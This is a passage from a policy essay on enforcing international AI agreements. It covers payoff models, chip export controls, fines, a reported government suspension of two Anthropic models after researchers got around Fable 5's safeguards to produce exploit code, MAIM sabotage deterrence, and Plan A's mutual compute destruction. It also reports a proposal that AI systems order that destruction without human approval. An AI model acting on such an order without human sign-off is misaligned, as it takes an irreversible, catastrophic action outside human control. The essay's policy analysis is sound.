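After *t* years the gain is 40(1.6^*t* − 1.3^*t*) and the loss is 15 × 1.3^*t*. They are equal when (1.6/1.3)^*t* = 1.375, at about 18 months. After that, A gains more from the breach than it loses, even under the full embargo. Smaller groups would have to act sooner, within about 15 months for B, C and D alone and about 11 months for C, D, E and F without B.

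Slowing an offender's growth works better than imposing a one-off loss when its capacity is compounding. Suppose the five act after a year, when A has 45 percent of all capacity. A one-off loss of 19.5 units cuts A's share to 36 percent, but if A then keeps growing by 60 percent a year, its share is back up to 46 percent two years later. A penalty that instead holds A's growth to 10 percent a year reduces its share to 37 percent over the same two years, and the share keeps falling.

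### Who pays for punishment

Every member may want a violator punished but prefer that others do it. This is second-order free riding, in which members leave enforcing an agreement to others even if they keep it themselves.

Suppose each of the five members that joins an embargo loses 3 in sales and gives every member, itself included, 1 in security. If all five join, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. A member that quietly keeps selling gets 4 from the others' efforts and loses nothing. Each of the five therefore does better by selling, and if they all sell, A escapes any penalty. Two changes to the rules would reverse this:

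| Rule | Payoff from joining when the other four join | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Each member bears its own losses | 2 | 4 |
| All five share the losses equally | 2 | 1.6 |
| Those who join divide a deposit of 15 that A has forfeited | 5 | 4 |

**Sharing costs** works in this example because joining raises a member's security by 1 and its costs by only 0.6. It also helps when the burden is uneven, as with an embargo on chipmaking machines, where most of the losses would fall on the country that makes them. But members could also free ride on the compensation fund by leaving others to pay into it, so they would all have to contribute before anyone breaches the agreement.

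**Penalties that reward those who impose them** work only if the reward is large enough. Here the deposit has to exceed 10, so that each of the five receives more than the 2 it would gain by staying out. But members then have a reason to find A guilty, so inspectors with no share in the deposit should decide whether a breach has occurred.

**Automatic penalties** take effect unless members vote to stop them. This saves time and forces any government that wants to protect the offender to say so openly. Since 1995, a ruling by a World Trade Organization panel has stood unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But the losing side can appeal, and in 2019 the appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new judges. A strong member can therefore disable an automatic system by blocking appointments. An agreement could guard against this by keeping judges in office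 until their successors arrive.

Members could also penalise anyone who fails to punish a breach, much as Nordhaus's club penalises outsiders, but somebody would have to bear the cost of that penalty too.

### What the levers can do

| Lever | Who holds it | How soon it bites | Cost to the user | Effect on the strongest actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Large importers such as the EU | Weeks to months | Loss of the product | Useful if several large markets act together |
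| Chips, equipment and materials | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, China | Months, because installed chips keep running | Lost sales and retaliation | Potentially strong, but most suppliers depend on the leader |
| Finance | Mainly the United States and large investors | Weeks, for firms that need new money | Lost returns | Weak against a state, stronger against a firm |
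| Access to models | Leading developers and their governments | Hours | Lost revenue and trust | Very little, because the leader holds the lever |
| Legal fines | Regulators and courts where a firm trades | Years | Small | Weak, because a leader can afford them |
| Sabotage | States with strong intelligence services | Days to months | Retaliation | Possible, but more likely to delay than to stop |
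| Force | Major military powers | Hours to days | War | Possible only at extreme risk |

**Chip export controls** have the longest record in AI. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their chipmaking machines the following year. The controls probably help explain China's small share of the world's AI computing power, although American firms also had more money to spend. Smuggled chips and rented computing power made up part of the shortfall, and China's best models stayed within months of the leading ones.

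The controls also show how commercial pressure can weaken a penalty. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences, according to a news headline in Gwern's *‘AI economics’ directory*. Unlike a tariff, which brings in revenue while a penalty stays in place, this arrangement paid the government to relax one.

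In this case the strongest actor was restraining its nearest rival. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in principle use the same chokepoints against American developers, but all four rely on the United States for their security. China has more freedom. In September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China announced broad controls on rare earth exports in October, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. A supplier can therefore make even the strongest actor back down if it controls something scarce and can withstand retaliation. But China was protecting its own companies, and a smaller state acting for everyone's benefit would have less reason to risk retaliation.

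Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on its annualised revenue in the spring, Anthropic's maximum fine would be $900 million, less than the reported cost of its five-year contract with Accenture. A fine of that size would not deter a leading company that expected a breach to make it dominant.

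The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This would hurt the company much more than a fine, because it would lose European customers while its competitors kept theirs. The law requires providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit a company's size or growth. Neither fines nor recalls could punish concentration itself unless legislators added such a limit.

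Exclusion would cost a developer more if it covered more markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that LaForge and Orr hope for a joint agenda in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. If these countries wanted to use market access to enforce an agreement, they would have to decide in advance which breaches lead to exclusion, since their own companies would otherwise lobby them heavily in the middle of a dispute.

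**Cutting off finance** could work faster against a firm, because developers buy chips with investors' money. A funding round in 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. Barring pension funds and banks from financing a developer in breach might slow its next compute purchase within weeks. This would do little against a state that could fund AI development from taxes.

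### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued the company a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the directive applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it did not exempt citizens of allied countries.

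Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic plays down the finding in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

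The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

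A government can therefore stop a leading developer on its own territory within hours, far faster than any treaty body could. The same power lets it cut off foreign users, whether over a security flaw or during a dispute over trade or taxes. Washington gave a security reason and asked nothing of other countries, so the episode is not evidence of blackmail. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

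Cutting off access to its models also harms the leader. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would go home and that investors would doubt whether those companies were a safe investment. Each cut-off also gives other countries a stronger reason to build or buy alternatives, which would make the next one less effective. While those countries still depend on the leader's models, an agreement that allowed members to withdraw access as a penalty could give the leader a lawful excuse to cut them off. The parties could reduce this danger by requiring several other members to approve any cut-off by the leader.

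### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't outgrow the leader or cut off its supplies might threaten to disable the leader's AI project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this threat and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, a state considering an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to start if the bid is likely to fail. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to an attack on a data centre.

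The threat of sabotage deters a leader from bidding for dominance only if rivals are likely enough to notice the bid in time, decide to act, and succeed. Suppose a successful bid is worth 10 to the leader and a failed one is worth −5. If *s* is the chance of effective sabotage, the bid is worth 10 − 15*s* on average, so deterrence works only if *s* is above two thirds. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of completing each of these three steps, *s* is only 51 percent and the leader goes ahead. At 90 percent each, *s* is 73 percent and the leader holds back. The leader must also believe that sabotage is this likely to work, and rivals may not be able to prove their abilities without revealing how to block them.

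**Thresholds.** Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve very rapidly. But automation increases by degrees, and a project that goes from automating 70 percent of its research to 80 and then 90 percent crosses no obvious line. A rival deciding when to act therefore risks either attacking a harmless project or waiting until it is too late.

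**Visibility.** Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that observing a rival's AI progress is harder than proponents of the deterrence theory acknowledge. The experience of outside evaluators supports him. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it judged the company's acceleration, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to reach a similar judgment without permission. The theory's proponents favour openness about what happens in data centres, which would help, but a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide the information its rivals need.

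The target might treat sabotage as an act of war. The proposed safeguards are an escalation ladder, which is a sequence of responses that both sides know in advance, and data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Knowing the sequence would make misunderstandings less likely, but a state that thought it was about to lose everything could still skip the lower steps.

**Hardened facilities.** A state could protect its data centres from sabotage or spread them over many places. Construction on that scale takes years and is hard to hide, so rivals would have time to object, but once it was complete, the threat of sabotage would be much weaker. Even unprotected sites can be replaced. If a country's stock of chips triples every year and it loses 90 percent of its chips, new deliveries restore the old total in about seven months, provided the chip factories survive.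 Sabotage also can't erase what researchers have learned.

*Superintelligence Strategy* responds more generally that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotaging a project is easier than protecting it, so rejecting the theory would not make the threat go away. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks states can choose whether to live with sabotage, but it doesn't establish that the resulting standoff is stable. The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the proposal reasonable if its assumptions hold, but notes that there are several.

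The Lowy Institute published a broader criticism, that a shared risk of catastrophe won't stop states from racing, as in Tan's model. This objection is weaker against MAIM, because sabotage would deny the prize specifically to the state that races.

MAIM is also limited as a way to prevent concentration of power because only states able to sabotage a project can use it, and the leader is probably best able to do so. In the six-actor example, B might deter A, but A could also disable B's project and call it self-defence. C, D, E and F would have no say in either decision.

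### Plan A and mutual hostages

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) includes a similar threat in a treaty. The nonprofit calls its scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported this in July as a proposal to slow everything down.

In the Plan A scenario, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, cites an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and says an AI project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, so that they can advance at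 the same pace. Other states get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but almost no vote.

The penalty for cheating is "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop unless China kept sending encrypted permission to continue. China's data centres would be in Canada, where the United States would have the same power over them. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its computing power.

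Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* supports much of the plan but questions whether this penalty is credible. Plan A holds back software while hardware keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year today would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040, so a punishment that came a few days late could achieve nothing.

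China might also decide not to punish. If the United States cheated, it would already be ahead and could copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres. China would lose its own data centres in the exchange, and would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much, because each country keeps some chips in storage and America's stock is much larger. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the punishment would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a small early example of the resistance this would meet.

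A third advanced participant would bring back the free-rider problem. If Europe had data centres that only China could reach, the United States would have to rely on China to punish Europe, and China might collude with Europe instead.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wipe out most of two economies. Forethought also proposes starting with the opposite policy, a freeze on hardware with slow progress in software, because members could later add chips much more easily than they could agree to destroy them. However, it cautions that capability gained through more hardware may be easier to make safe than capability gained through better software.

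The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous step in AI might be apparent only to experts who disagree. The essay adds that a country less dependent on AI chips might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but still thought that openness plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. Openness alone may do so, but it is less clear that two rivals would be safer if the threat were added without rules for using it.

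In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman contrasts the exposed data centres with nuclear forces. A state can wait before responding if its missiles can survive an attack, but if its data centres are easy targets, it may feel it has to seize them or strike first. He also points out that Canada and Mongolia would have their own views.

### A graduated response

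An agreement could reserve its heaviest penalties for breaches that continue after milder penalties. Each step in the sequence below takes effect automatically unless the members other than the accused vote to stop it. Days are counted from the first credible alarm.

| Deadline | Step | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Notice | One credible alarm | The accused explains itself and freezes the disputed activity |
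| Day 14 | Inspection | The explanation leaves doubts | Inspectors run a second, independent test |
| Day 30 | Suspension | The test confirms a breach, or the accused refuses inspection | The accused loses its votes and all new chips and equipment |
| Day 60 | Forfeiture | The breach continues | Members who enforce the suspension divide the deposit |
| Day 90 | Collective exclusion | The breach still continues | Members close their markets and stop all finance and AI trade |

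Chip restrictions come before financial measures because stopping deliveries slows the offender's growth while the members work through the remaining steps. Every step should also have published conditions for lifting it, such as a month of verified compliance, since an offender that can't end its punishment has no reason to end the breach. If inspectors clear the accused, the members compensate it for the freeze. States might still consider sabotage and force, but the list excludes them because a treaty that authorised them would give its strongest members a pretext for war.

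In the example at the start of this section, A would gain 2.3 units of capacity in 90 days and stand to lose 16. If all five other members enforced the penalties, the breach would be unprofitable even if they took 15 months to discover it. Without B, they would have to discover it within about 8 months. If AI progress became as fast as Forethought fears, 90 days would be far too long, and the members would have to rely on the freeze in the first three days and on keeping stocks of compute small.

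Enforcement usually weakens before it collapses, and the early signs are fairly easy to recognise. Members start asking for exemptions for their own companies, or sell licences to break the embargo. Deadlines pass without a decision, the compensation fund runs short, and only small members are penalised. Falling prices for smuggled chips in the offender's market suggest that more are getting through. An actor that begins to stockpile chips or replace foreign suppliers may be preparing to survive exclusion, so members should ask for an explanation before any breach occurs. The most direct measure of whether a penalty is working is the offender's growth rate. If it hasn't fallen within a few months of suspension, the members have to strengthen the penalty while they are still stronger than the offender.
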